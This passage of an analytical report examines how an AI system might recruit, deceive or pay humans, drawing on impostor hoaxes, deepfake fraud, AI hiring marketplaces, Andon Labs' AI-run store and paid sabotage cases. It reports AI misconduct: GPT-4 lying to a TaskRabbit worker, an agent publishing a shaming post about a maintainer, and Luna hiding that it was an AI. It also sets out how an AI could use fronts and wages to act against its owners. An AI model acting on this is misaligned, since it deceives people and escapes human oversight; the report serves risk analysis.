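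The expert witnesses agreed that such things happened because of "a strong human instinct to obey perceived authority", but two of the four people the caller told to search or guard the employee that evening refused. A cook spoke to the caller for several minutes, told the assistant manager that the situation was unacceptable, and went back to work. The hoax ended later, when a maintenance worker took the phone and he and several colleagues decided that the call was a fraud.

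The cook's refusal did not help the employee, because he raised no alarm and the caller asked for somebody else. In the earlier calculation about knowing accomplices, he would count as a refuser who doesn't report. An AI that was refused in the same way could also ask someone else.

Reports of the hoaxes did not stop the caller. McDonald's legal department had documented them, and Acree found enough evidence that the company had deliberately chosen not to warn its restaurants and that a warning would have prevented further cases. The company had, however, trained its staff to cooperate with the police. The jury awarded the employee about $6.1 million and the assistant manager $1.1 million, but the appeals court reduced the assistant manager's award.

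The caller used the restaurant's authority as well as that of the police. As Acree points out, the employee faced both a false claim of police authority and the real authority of her own supervisors. An AI that deceived one manager could likewise gain some control over that manager's staff without deceiving each of them.

### Payments on an impostor's orders

In January 2024, police in Hong Kong learned of a fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm. An employee in its Hong Kong office had joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to the police, quoted by Hong Kong Free Press (2024), everyone on the call except the victim was an imitation. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee put aside his initial suspicions and sent the fraudsters about $25.6 million in 15 transfers.

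Making payments for a chief financial officer is ordinary work in a finance department, so the fraudsters did not have to change this man's opinions. His suspicions could have protected the company, but the call may have eased them. If so, he had in effect checked the order with the people faking it. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* reports that the fraud was discovered only after contact with the company's headquarters, which the fraudsters did not control.

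The Arup case is unusually large, but the type of fraud is common. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Its business email compromise category covers payments people make on instructions that falsely appear to come from an executive, supplier, lawyer or other business contact, so it is broader than executive impersonation. Another category covers impersonation of government officials.

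| Reported losses | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
| Government impersonation | $394 million | $406 million | $798 million |

Losses from business email compromise were only 3 percent higher in 2025 than in 2023, although AI tools for writing messages and imitating voices improved greatly in between. Better defenses may have offset better fakes. Government impersonation looks more worrying, since losses nearly doubled in a year. Complaints rose from 17,367 to 32,424, while the average loss stayed at around $24,000. More people reported losing money to false officials, but it is unclear from the figures whether the impostors had become more convincing or had just contacted more people.

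Some payments fail even after the victim has obeyed. In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The receiving bank had a warning about the account from an earlier case and asked the city's bank to confirm the instructions, which turned out to be false. The city's bank then recalled the money. In 2025, banks froze 58 percent of the $1.16 billion at stake in 3,900 cases where the FBI asked them to freeze stolen funds. Victims had reported these cases quickly enough for a freeze to be worth trying, so the share for all frauds is lower.

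### Cloned voices

According to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), the 2025 figures were the center's first to include a section on AI, so they cannot show a trend. The FBI linked 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses to AI, mostly from investment fraud. Businesses reported 135 cases of business email compromise involving AI, including AI-written messages and cloned voices. They lost $30.3 million, about 1 percent of all losses in that category. Victims also reported losing more than $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice.

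These numbers probably understate the role of AI, especially when cloned voices are convincing, because victims who don't realize that a voice was artificial won't mention it. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI acknowledges this problem.

Distress scams exploit the target's affection for a relative rather than deference to authority. By cloning the relative's voice, an AI with no personal ties to the target could exploit that relationship for a few minutes. The FBI counts complaints and losses but has no record of the people who hung up or called the relative back, so its figures cannot show how often a cloned voice works.

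### Why reported cases are mostly successes

Nearly every case of this kind has the same problem. Suppose an impostor phones 100,000 offices and one in every 1,000 obeys, making 100 victims. If half of the victims and one in 10,000 of the people who hung up report the call, the police will hear of 50 successes and about 10 refusals. Someone who read only the police files would conclude that five out of six people obey.

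We can infer little about an impostor's success rate from the number of known successes unless we also know how many people the impostor approached. For the restaurant hoaxes, we can estimate how many calls the caller would have had to make at different success rates. In the table, we assume that one caller made 70 successful calls over ten years.

| Share of calls that succeeded | Calls needed | Calls per week |
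|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 70,000 | about 135 |
| 1 in 100 | 7,000 | about 13 |
| 1 in 10 | 700 | about 1 |

If only one in 1,000 calls had succeeded, the caller would have had to make 135 calls a week for a decade. A man with a job could hardly have done that, so the true rate was probably well above one in 1,000. It could still have been far below the 22.5 percent of Milgram's participants who obeyed to the end when the experimenter gave orders by telephone. The estimate would change if several people made the calls or if many victims kept silent.

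Email fraud has no such limit. If one message in 1,000 succeeded, the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise in 2025 would represent about 25 million messages, or 68,000 a day. Criminals could easily send that many, and the real success rate may be lower. An AI that could phone people as cheaply as criminals send emails could also succeed with a very low rate, if it could use any of a large number of people. If it had to deceive one particular administrator, the reported cases would greatly overstate its chance of success.

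Many successes are also missing from the records, because victims are ashamed or see no point in complaining. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, more than seven times the losses reported to the FBI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Its estimates for cryptocurrency and AI fraud are also about 7.1 times the FBI's figures, so the federation seems to have assumed that victims report about 14 percent of losses of every kind, which is unlikely to be exactly right for any of them. Even on that assumption, there would be about six dollars of unreported losses for each dollar reported, while unrecorded refusals could outnumber the successes by thousands to one.

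### A maintainer who refused

In February 2026, an AI agent put public pressure on a software maintainer without success. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps decide which changes go into matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted code meant to make the library slightly faster, and Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about him (Willison, 2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* records that the post accused Shambaugh of bias and "gatekeeping" and made claims that he disputed.

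The project did not accept the code, but the post persuaded some onlookers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link to its post instead of reading his account or the full discussion. His estimate is informal and covers only people who chose to comment. Even if it is accurate, the agent persuaded people who had no power to accept its code, but not the few who did.

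The agent was in a much weaker position than the man who phoned the restaurants. It represented no institution, and it had been rejected because it was an AI. Shambaugh could also point to a written rule and consult other maintainers, just as the nurses who refused to give an overdose of Valium could consult their colleagues. As with the Michigan letters, shaming works only if the audience approves of what the accuser wants, and the people whose opinion mattered most to the project had made the rule.

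The case is a poor test of how well such pressure works. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would have turned it down anyway. It is also unclear how far the agent acted on its own. Its anonymous operator came forward in mid-February and called it a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

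Shambaugh also faced consequences for refusing. The technology site Ars Technica published an article about the dispute with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented, then retracted it. A less patient volunteer might accept a small change to avoid another week like that. He would have little reason to tell anyone, so cases where this kind of pressure succeeds may go unreported. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes a similar response from another agent, which published several complaints about the volunteer editors who had banned it.

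### How long the obedience lasted

The restaurant caller kept control for an afternoon and evening, and the Arup employee made a series of transfers for what he thought was a single confidential deal. Neither impostor still had anyone working for him the following month. The longer someone impersonates a chief financial officer, the greater the risk that the real one will mention he never sent the order. Giving an approval or a password takes only a moment, so an AI that needed nothing more could finish before anyone checked. It would have much more trouble directing a construction project in the name of an executive who was still coming to the office.

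Investment fraud is a large exception. Americans reported losing $8.6 billion to it in 2025, nearly three times as much as they lost to business email compromise. In the cryptocurrency version, which the FBI describes as a long-term scam, criminals befriend people online, show them false profits and encourage them to invest more. The bureau warned 3,780 victims that year, and 78 percent of them had not known they were being scammed. Some were about to sell a house or empty a retirement account.

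These victims continued because they thought they were making themselves rich, not because they were ordered to. Since they were acting for themselves, no employer or colleague would routinely check what they were doing. Keeping them interested also takes a lot of conversation. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia force human trafficking victims to do this work, which an AI could do itself.

Another of the FBI's cases shows that criminals can also use a deceived person as a helper. The Oregon city's money went to the account of a man who was himself the victim of a scam. A month earlier, the same account had received more than $1.3 million from a home buyer in Missouri, and he had received instructions to send $1 million of it to Hong Kong. He could move money without understanding where it came from, but a freeze by his bank ended his usefulness. To keep helping for months, people need a reason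 that still holds up after they call the bank or the head office, and the most common such reason is a wage.

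## AI systems that hire people: a marketplace and a store

A printer can print leaflets for a party he votes against, and a driver can deliver them without reading one. Nobody has to persuade either man that the party is right, because both work for a wage. In lawful work, pay may therefore replace persuasion. In Kaiser's cost model, a wage offsets the difficulty of the act and leaves the attitude unchanged. The Swedish vaccination trial is a small example, in which a payment of $24 increased vaccination more than any of the nudges.

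An employer can also post an advertisement and wait for people who want the job to apply, instead of asking people one at a time, as the AI does in the calculation about knowing accomplices.

An employer still has to convince workers that it will pay them. A company with a payroll and a good reputation rarely has to argue this, and its workers can sue if it doesn't pay. An AI agent with no track record has a harder time convincing them.

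### A hired worker in 2023

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on its GPT-4 model described an early test by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that was checking the model for dangerous abilities. The center had GPT-4 ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, GPT-4 said that it was not and that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle.

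A researcher operated the web browser for GPT-4, so the test did not show that the model could have hired anyone alone. The test is now mostly of historical interest, because current AI agents can use websites and make payments themselves. But the worker cared about more than the fee. He wanted to know who was asking, and GPT-4 lied to get past the question.

### The RentAHuman marketplace

RentAHuman, the website that The Decoder suspected of being a joke, opened in early February 2026. JURIST's legal commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) insists that the platform is real. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* explains that people list their services, and someone's AI agent can find a person, message them and book a job such as a delivery or a photograph. Agents and people can also post tasks and wait for applicants.

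The platform said it had 539,000 registered workers two weeks after it opened, and more than 776,000 by July. Signing up takes little effort, and the JURIST commentator did it mostly out of curiosity. Landes noted in an early report, *Rent-a-Human*, that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles when the site claimed more than 70,000 people. Registration is therefore better evidence of a favorable attitude than of actual work.

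The best evidence about the jobs comes from *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, for which Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 task listings publicly visible on February 20. Many listings sought more than one worker, and together they had 12,049 places. The median pay offered was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered under $10. Actual payments may have differed.

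Ninety-nine of the listings (32.7 percent) came through channels meant for software. Some used an API, which lets any program send instructions to the site. The others used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools.

| Channel | Listings | Applications | Share of places filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 204 | 21,393 | 1.1% |
| API | 52 | 4,906 | 0.4% |
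| MCP | 47 | 3,654 | 0.3% |
| All | 303 | 29,953 | 0.8% |

The paper's totals are inconsistent. The text gives 50,953 applications, but the table's 29,953 is more credible because it matches the sum of the three channels. The text also gives 295 filled places, which would be 2.4 percent of those on offer, not 0.8 percent. Elsewhere, it gives 295 as the number of listings with at least one place filled, which cannot be right because 168 of the 303 listings were still open and 50 had been cancelled. Whether 0.8 or 2.4 percent of places were filled, at least 97 percent were empty.

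The fill rate was low because too few employers went through with a hire, even though plenty of workers were willing to apply. The typical listing drew 29 applications, and even on the least favorable figures there were about 100 applications for every place filled. The rate also exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some listings were only days old and a few offered hundreds of places for tasks such as following a social media account for $1.

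Some employers may have taken the work without paying. Of 37 listings marked as completed, 35 recorded no filled places. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that the posters collected proof of the work from applicants and then closed the listings. To test the process, one of the two researchers applied for a task that required following an Instagram page, did so and sent in a screenshot. The poster never accepted the application or paid. One trial cannot show how common this was, and some of the completed listings may have been tests of the site.

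### Whether the employers were AI

A job posted through software may still come from a human employer rather than an autonomous AI. A person can write the listing and send it through the API, or use an AI agent and approve each step. According to JURIST, an agent on the site usually works for a company or a developer.

Some of the listings look automated. One account posted 20 of them with a median gap of 28 seconds. Others told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that a program is more likely to make than a person. These signs suggest that software wrote or sent the listings, but they don't show whose idea the tasks were. The 32.7 percent figure is also a minimum for software, because a bot can use an ordinary web browser and look like a human visitor. The share of listings that an AI thought of by itself could be close to zero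 or more than a third.

Workers were no better informed, because the site's records labeled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through software. People who viewed the software listings applied almost as often as people who viewed the others, at 4.8 percent against 5.5 percent. Everyone had joined a site that advertises AI employers, so the prospect of working for one had evidently not put them off applying.

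The workers also knew little about the purpose of the tasks. One automated system posted seven listings that asked people to phone organizations and report what they learned, such as a public institution's opening hours. Another account requested photographs of a glacier with the location data intact. A third asked for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. The opening hours might have been meant for an online map or for planning a burglary. The worker could not tell which, and neither could Mehta and Deshkumar, who had all 303 listings.

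This is unknowing help at level 3 of the compliance scale, or level 2 if the task is a two-minute phone call. The gap between attitudes and behavior could even help the employer, since a person who tells a pollster that AI has too much power can still accept $10 to photograph a glacier.

### Trying to earn money there

Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, spent two days looking for work on the site and earned nothing. He was open to odd jobs, and his article, republished by Ars Technica as *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), mentions that he had worked snack stands and sold his blood plasma. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, no agent contacted him even when he asked for only $5 an hour. He then applied to listen to a podcast and post about it for $10, but got no reply.

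An agent called Adi offered Rogers $110 to take flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office on behalf of an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then an email. He wrote that the messages gave him "the ick". The offer was more than four times the site's median, but the agent's persistence seems to have made the job less attractive. An agent can easily send a tenth message, but doing so may be a poor way to win over someone already unsure about his employer.

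Another task did get done. In March, an account called Klawfman offered $270 for someone to free a lobster, and a diver, Karim Alvarez, released one and filmed it on the seabed. Alvarez later complained that he had worked for two days without pay. According to Futurism's *Liberation Day*, the people behind Klawfman replied that they had sent the money and that the site "barely works for human users". Futurism adds that the job was not strictly automated. Alvarez was willing to do a strange errand for an employer he could hardly have known, but the payment dispute may discourage him from doing another.

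On its Y Combinator page, *RentAHuman*, the company claimed 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks, or about four cents per user. Revenue is not the same as workers' pay, but so little revenue does not suggest a busy market.

These are problems of a new and badly run business, and an AI employer that paid promptly could avoid most of them. RentAHuman's record is therefore weak evidence that people will not work for AI. Landes describes a $40 job to collect a parcel that drew 30 applicants and still went undone. Applying takes little effort, so the only way to learn whether people would turn up is to hire them.

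### Luna's store

In the spring of 2026, Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, gave an agent named Luna a shop on Union Street in San Francisco and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna, built on Anthropic's model Claude, had a budget of $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* reports that Andon Labs' founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, told ABC News they wanted to see how AI models behave in situations the founders expect to become common.

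The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna chose the name, look, stock, prices and hours of the shop, Andon Market. Luna also commissioned a mural and watched the shop through security cameras. To find staff, it advertised on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes.

Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said that disclosing this in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". The loan-renewal calls lend that fear some support, because AI callers sold far less when they disclosed what they were. But job applicants stand to gain money rather than spend it. Hundreds of thousands of people signed up with RentAHuman knowing that it offered work for AI agents, and some computer science students applied to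 Andon Market out of curiosity, though Luna turned them down because they had no retail experience. There was also no sign in Jabarian and Henkel's hiring trial that an AI interviewer drives people away, though that interviewer was working for a human employer.

Reports differ on how many people Luna hired. Fortune (2026) mentions two full-time employees, while a part-time employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that there had been three hires. Either number is small, and the shop had no trouble filling its jobs.

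Luna was a poor manager in other ways. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 it did not need on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the front of the shop. The day after opening, it lost the staff schedule and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. Two doctors who visited in June could not buy anything, because Luna was offline and nobody had authorized the employee on duty to take a payment. They later ordered mugs by email, which took about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken. As of August, the store had not made a profit.

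### A dismissal that took several reminders

On August 14, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company believed this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person, but its own account makes Luna's part in the firing look much smaller.

1. Before the hiring, Luna wrote a handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal.
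2. Luna then lost track of the handbook. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news service, it formally recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals. On one of the shifts, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late.
3. Staff at Andon Labs stepped in. They asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and to consider whether the employee was a good fit, as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports.
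4. Luna proposed a formal warning. It agreed to a dismissal only after further prompting, when a staff member had told it about earlier warnings, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*.
5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had said that a conversation would be the best way to do it, and left the conversation to a human.

Petersson thought that a human manager would have acted much sooner. Andon Labs replayed the situation with other AI models and reported that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict, while weaker ones hesitated more. The replays are evidence of what a model will decide when asked, but in the shop Luna did not raise the question on its own.

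The dismissed employee was paid but mostly did not come on time, because nobody enforced the rules. Pay brings people to a job, but an employer also has to notice when they do it badly, and an AI that forgets its own handbook will not do that reliably. This may already be changing. The Next Web names Luna's model as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and The Star names it as Claude Opus 4.8, while KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* reports that by December a screen in the shop listed Claude Fable 5.2. A newer model might have caught the lateness in the first week.

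### What the people at Andon Labs supplied

*On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name on Andon Market's website, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. That is probably a fair description of the daily routine, but the decisions depended on things that people had provided.

| What the store needed | Who supplied it |
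|---|---|
| Premises | The founders, who signed a three-year lease |
| Starting money | Andon Labs |
| A legal employer and guaranteed pay | Andon Labs |
| Stock, prices, hours and choice of staff | Luna |
| Work inside the shop | The employees |
| Dismissal | Luna recommended it after prompting, and people at Andon Labs reviewed it and carried it out |

Andon Labs signed the lease and then handed the shop to Luna, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. The company was also the staff's legal employer. When the store opened, Andon Labs wrote that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", and added, "For now." Applicants to the store could therefore rely on a company that a court could force to pay their wages, unlike applicants on RentAHuman.

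An AI that wanted to hire people against its owners' wishes would have to replace the people in each row of the table. It might pay freelancers without a contract, using money it had stolen or earned. For anything larger, such as a warehouse with a staff, it would probably need a person or a company to act as a front. A landlord, a bank and a tax office would each have a reason to look at the arrangement, but none of them would necessarily notice anything odd. According to JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen warned some forty years ago that a company could lose all its humans without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same.

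One willing person at the top may be enough to satisfy all of these institutions. Here, two founders wanted the experiment to happen, so Luna did not have to persuade them. The leverage came from their permission, which consisted of a few decisions at level 2, and the wages followed from that permission.

Money is the other constraint. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, two full-time employees would cost about $83,000 a year, so $100,000 would pay them for a little over 14 months, with nothing left for rent or stock. A store that makes no profit can keep its staff only as long as its owners keep paying. An AI that earned more than it spent would not have this limit. Luna's only goal was to make a profit, but it had not done so by August.

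### What the employees made of it

The part-time employee who spoke to Pirate Wires called the work "the easiest job I've ever had" and described his manager as "a damn near non-entity". His colleague's firing had not upset him, since he had found the colleague unreliable. He was more worried that the store made no money. But Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers found having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting".

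Both reactions fit the idea that pay replaces persuasion. The first employee had no particular loyalty to Luna and came to work because the job was easy and the pay was safe. If the others kept coming in despite their disgust, they are a clearer example, because they cooperated even though their attitude was hostile. Their complaints also show a weakness of relying on pay alone, since people who dislike their manager may leave for the next job that pays as well.

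People with an easy job may not get much done. In the experiment by Maj and colleagues, people worked far more slowly under a robot supervisor. The employee's remark suggests something similar, although nobody measured how hard he worked.

Andon Labs' second shop, a café in Stockholm, suggests that workers contribute judgment as well as labor. Its AI manager, Mona, advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers. Fortune also reports that the café passed a labor inspection. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Willison (2026), citing the company's own post, reports that Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall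 of Shame".

The baristas could correct these mistakes because they knew what a café is for. Someone hired to phone a library and report its opening hours doesn't know what the information is for, and so can't tell a mistaken instruction from a sensible one. An AI that hides its purpose from its workers loses their help in spotting its errors. This matters little for a short errand, but a long project staffed by people who don't know what they are building would often go wrong, and the AI would have to find every error itself.

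### How far pay could go

The two cases suggest that people will apply for ordinary, lawful work from an AI, and some will do it, without sharing or knowing its aims. Wages from a company that everyone trusts are enough to get the work done, while an offer from an unknown account on a new website often isn't. Help with ordinary work could be very useful to an AI with money and a legal front, because such work makes up most of what building or moving things requires.

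Neither case shows how much more an AI would have to pay than a human employer. An experimenter could find out by posting identical jobs at several wages, naming a human employer in half the advertisements and an AI in the other half, and recording who applied and who turned up. If the AI had to offer $24 an hour to attract as many workers as a person offering $20, it would have to pay 20 percent more for being an AI. A second version could vary how much the advertisement revealed about the purpose of the work. Neither Andon Labs nor RentAHuman made such comparisons.

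Nobody at Andon Market had to act against their interests or conscience, either. Employees could have complained to Andon Labs about an improper order, and Petersson said the company would have stepped in over an illegal or unethical decision. The experiment therefore could not show whether the staff would have obeyed an order from Luna to falsify the accounts, or whether a raise would have persuaded them if they had refused.

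RentAHuman comes slightly closer, because some of the listings Mehta and Deshkumar found were for dishonest work. One poster offered $60 an hour for someone to take another person's place in job interviews and daily meetings, with "discretion" required, and a related listing from the same poster drew 72 applications. Applying took only the press of a button, and the records do not show that any of the applicants did the job. Police and court files contain clearer records of people who committed crimes for strangers they met online.

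## Criminal cases in which strangers were hired online

Since 2022, Russian intelligence services have hired people across Europe to set fires, paint graffiti and photograph infrastructure. Many of the recruits answered a message and never met the person who hired them. An AI without a body would be in much the same position as these organizers, so the cases are the closest available evidence on whether paying strangers still gets them to act when the act is a crime.

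### Paid sabotage in Europe

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, tracks these cases with the think tank GLOBSEC. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and 172 people who took part. About 95 percent of these people had no formal link to Russian intelligence.

Money was the most important motive. Only 26 of the 172 clearly supported the Kremlin, and most of those still accepted payment. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, cites a former Polish intelligence officer's estimate that money is the main motive in about 95 percent of recruitment cases in Poland.

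The pay was low. Experts at a RUSI workshop described payments of a few hundred to a few thousand euros. Graffiti might pay a few dollars, and one offer for putting up a camera was $400. Offers for murder and other grave crimes went as high as $10,000. Organizers often offered Ukrainians about a tenth of what they offered people in Western Europe.

Some recruits never got what the organizers had promised. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius in 2024 received a used vehicle, but not the €10,000 he expected. Dylan Earl, who organized an arson attack on a London warehouse, reportedly had his £9,000 fee cut because he did not wait for final confirmation (The Moscow Times, 2026). Cheated workers tend not to come back, but this matters little to an organizer who needs each person only once.

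The people who accepted were mostly poor or already in trouble with the law. Many were refugees, unemployed or in debt. Forty-four of the 172 had a criminal record, and 11 were under 18. About half had traveled to the country they attacked, most of them for a few hundred euros. In Kaiser's cost model, the same payment offsets more of the difficulty of acting for someone who has little money and no job to lose.

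These recruits did not need special access, because almost anyone can set a fire. An organizer could therefore take whoever accepted, and it did not matter that everyone with a steady job and a clean record refused. An AI that needed the help of one particular administrator could not recruit this way.

### What the recruits knew

Someone who agrees to burn down a warehouse knows that it is a crime but may not know who wants it burned. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* cites a source in a German security agency who said that low-level agents often do not know whether they are working for organized crime or a secret service. ICCT found that the youngest recruits often did not know who the true client was. By contrast, all but one of the 26 Kremlin supporters knew that they were acting for Russian intelligence.

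Some recruits were misled about the purpose of the crime. In one case, the organizers offered money in a white supremacist chat group to anyone who would attack a house, falsely claiming that people of color lived there. Anyone who accepted would have known that the attack was a crime but misunderstood its purpose.

Others may not have realized that they were doing anything criminal. RUSI reports that some Ukrainians did not know the true nature of their tasks, which could include carrying parcels or taking photographs. Such unknowing help is at level 3 of the compliance scale, while arson for an unknown client is at level 5. People asked to commit arson can tell it is a crime even if they don't know who the client is, so those who refuse can still report the request. However, a recruit who is arrested cannot tell the police much about the client.

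### How often the plots failed

The first count by ICCT and GLOBSEC covered 110 incidents up to July 2025. The news article *Russia's Crime Terror Nexus* reports that 89 went ahead and the authorities foiled 21, or 19 percent. But Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* reports that European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded. If both are right and cover the same attacks, at least 69 foiled plots never became public.

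That is plausible because security services have reasons to keep their successes secret, though they also have an interest in claiming them. The true failure rate could be well above 19 percent, but these sources cannot show how far above.

Arrest records have the opposite bias. If investigators mistake an arson attack for an electrical fault, the case never appears in a list of sabotage cases, so a study of people the police caught will make the work look riskier than it is. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and the authorities rarely identified the perpetrators. ICCT's list has only 15 incidents there in four years. If one in ten of the suspected attempts was Russian work, that year's total would be more than twice ICCT's four-year count.

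News coverage can make such attacks seem more common than they are. The 151 known incidents amount to about three a month across a continent of several hundred million people, but each fire can make national headlines for days. Reporters may also suspect Russia in cases that turn out to be ordinary crime. As with the hoax callers, nobody knows how many people saw an offer and ignored it, which would be the most useful number to have.

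Experts at the RUSI workshop pointed out that a failed attack can still spread fear and use up police time, so an organizer who wants fear can accept a high failure rate. But an AI that needed to obtain a specific file or have a specific machine switched off would gain nothing from a failed attempt, which might also alert the people guarding the target.

### Americans who hosted computers for North Korean workers

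North Korea sends skilled programmers to take remote jobs at American companies under false identities, because sanctions keep them from working there openly. The programmers need someone in the United States to receive the employer's laptop and keep it running, so that they appear to be in the country. Several Americans have gone to prison for hosting these laptops.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*, a March 2026 press release, describes three men who let overseas workers use their names to get jobs. One, Alexander Travis, was an active-duty soldier. The employers paid about $1.28 million in salaries, most of which went abroad. The judge ordered the men to forfeit sums that add up to almost exactly that amount, so each man's sum is probably the salary that workers earned in his name.

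The table compares what the hosts received with what the workers earned. It also includes Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who hosted laptops at home, and two men sentenced in 2026. Their pay figures come from Fortune (2025) and Security Boulevard's *Americans Sentenced for Hosting Laptop Farms for N. Korean Worker Scams* (2026).

| Host | Received | Earned through the scheme | Host's share |
|---|---|---|---|
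| Alexander Travis | $51,397 | $193,265 | 27% |
| Jason Salazar | $4,500 | $409,876 | 1% |
| Audricus Phagnasay | $3,450 | $681,926 | 0.5% |
| Christina Chapman | $176,850 | about $17 million | 1% |
| Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince (separate schemes) | $104,100 | about $1.2 million | 9% |

Phagnasay must forfeit nearly 200 times what he received. Travis got 12 months in prison, and Knoot and Prince got 18 months each, according to CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*. The hosts probably didn't expect to be caught, since no one would accept these penalties for a few thousand dollars. The U.S. attorney in the first case said the work had seemed like "easy money" to them.

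The three men knew they were deceiving employers, because they let the workers send false résumés in their names. It is less clear whether they knew who the workers were. They pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which does not require knowing that the money was going to North Korea.

Most of the people who helped these schemes knew nothing about them. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* reports that Chapman helped workers get jobs at 309 companies. Managers at each company hired and paid someone they believed to be an ordinary employee, so one knowing helper was enough to get help from hundreds of employers. In another case, two men helped workers use the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology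 Worker Scheme*.

The North Korean workers could do the jobs but lacked a legal identity and an American address. An AI that could do paid remote work would lack the same things, and a person like Chapman could supply them. Some of these schemes went on for years, much longer than the restaurant managers or the Arup employee complied. The hosts had a reason to keep cooperating because they kept getting paid.

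These are only the hosts prosecutors caught. Knoot and Prince were the seventh and eighth people in five months to be sentenced for running such operations. Either investigators have become good at finding hosts or there are many to find, but court records alone are not enough to tell which.

### Bribes for customer data at Coinbase

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer support agents to copy customer records. The criminals used the records to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money. Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) describes cash offers to "a small group of insiders" and reports that the breach affected less than 1 percent of customers who trade each month. The company refused to pay a $20 million ransom and fired the agents. The breach may cost Coinbase up to $400 million.

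A lawsuit against TaskUs, the outsourcing firm that employed the agents, alleges a much larger conspiracy. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes the plaintiffs' allegations that the criminals paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account, that one agent sometimes took 200 photographs a day, that she and an accomplice recruited colleagues over several months, and that team leaders were also complicit. TaskUs denies the allegations and says it found only two employees who stole data. No court had ruled on the claims when Weiss reported them.

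The bribes were very large compared with the agents' wages. The support staff earned less than $5,000 a year, according to the newsletter writer Molly White, so the $200 for a single photograph would have equaled at least two weeks' wages. If the criminals paid that much for each of the 200 photographs, the agent would have earned $40,000 in a day, more than eight years' wages. The figures in the lawsuit may be exaggerated, but even a tenth of that would be hard for many people on such a wage to turn down.

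This is knowing help at level 5, because support agents know they must not photograph customers' accounts for strangers, even if these agents did not know exactly what the buyers would do with the pictures. The case is also closer than the sabotage cases to what an AI might need, because the criminals wanted people with access. But any agent who could open customer records would do, and a large support center employs many of them.

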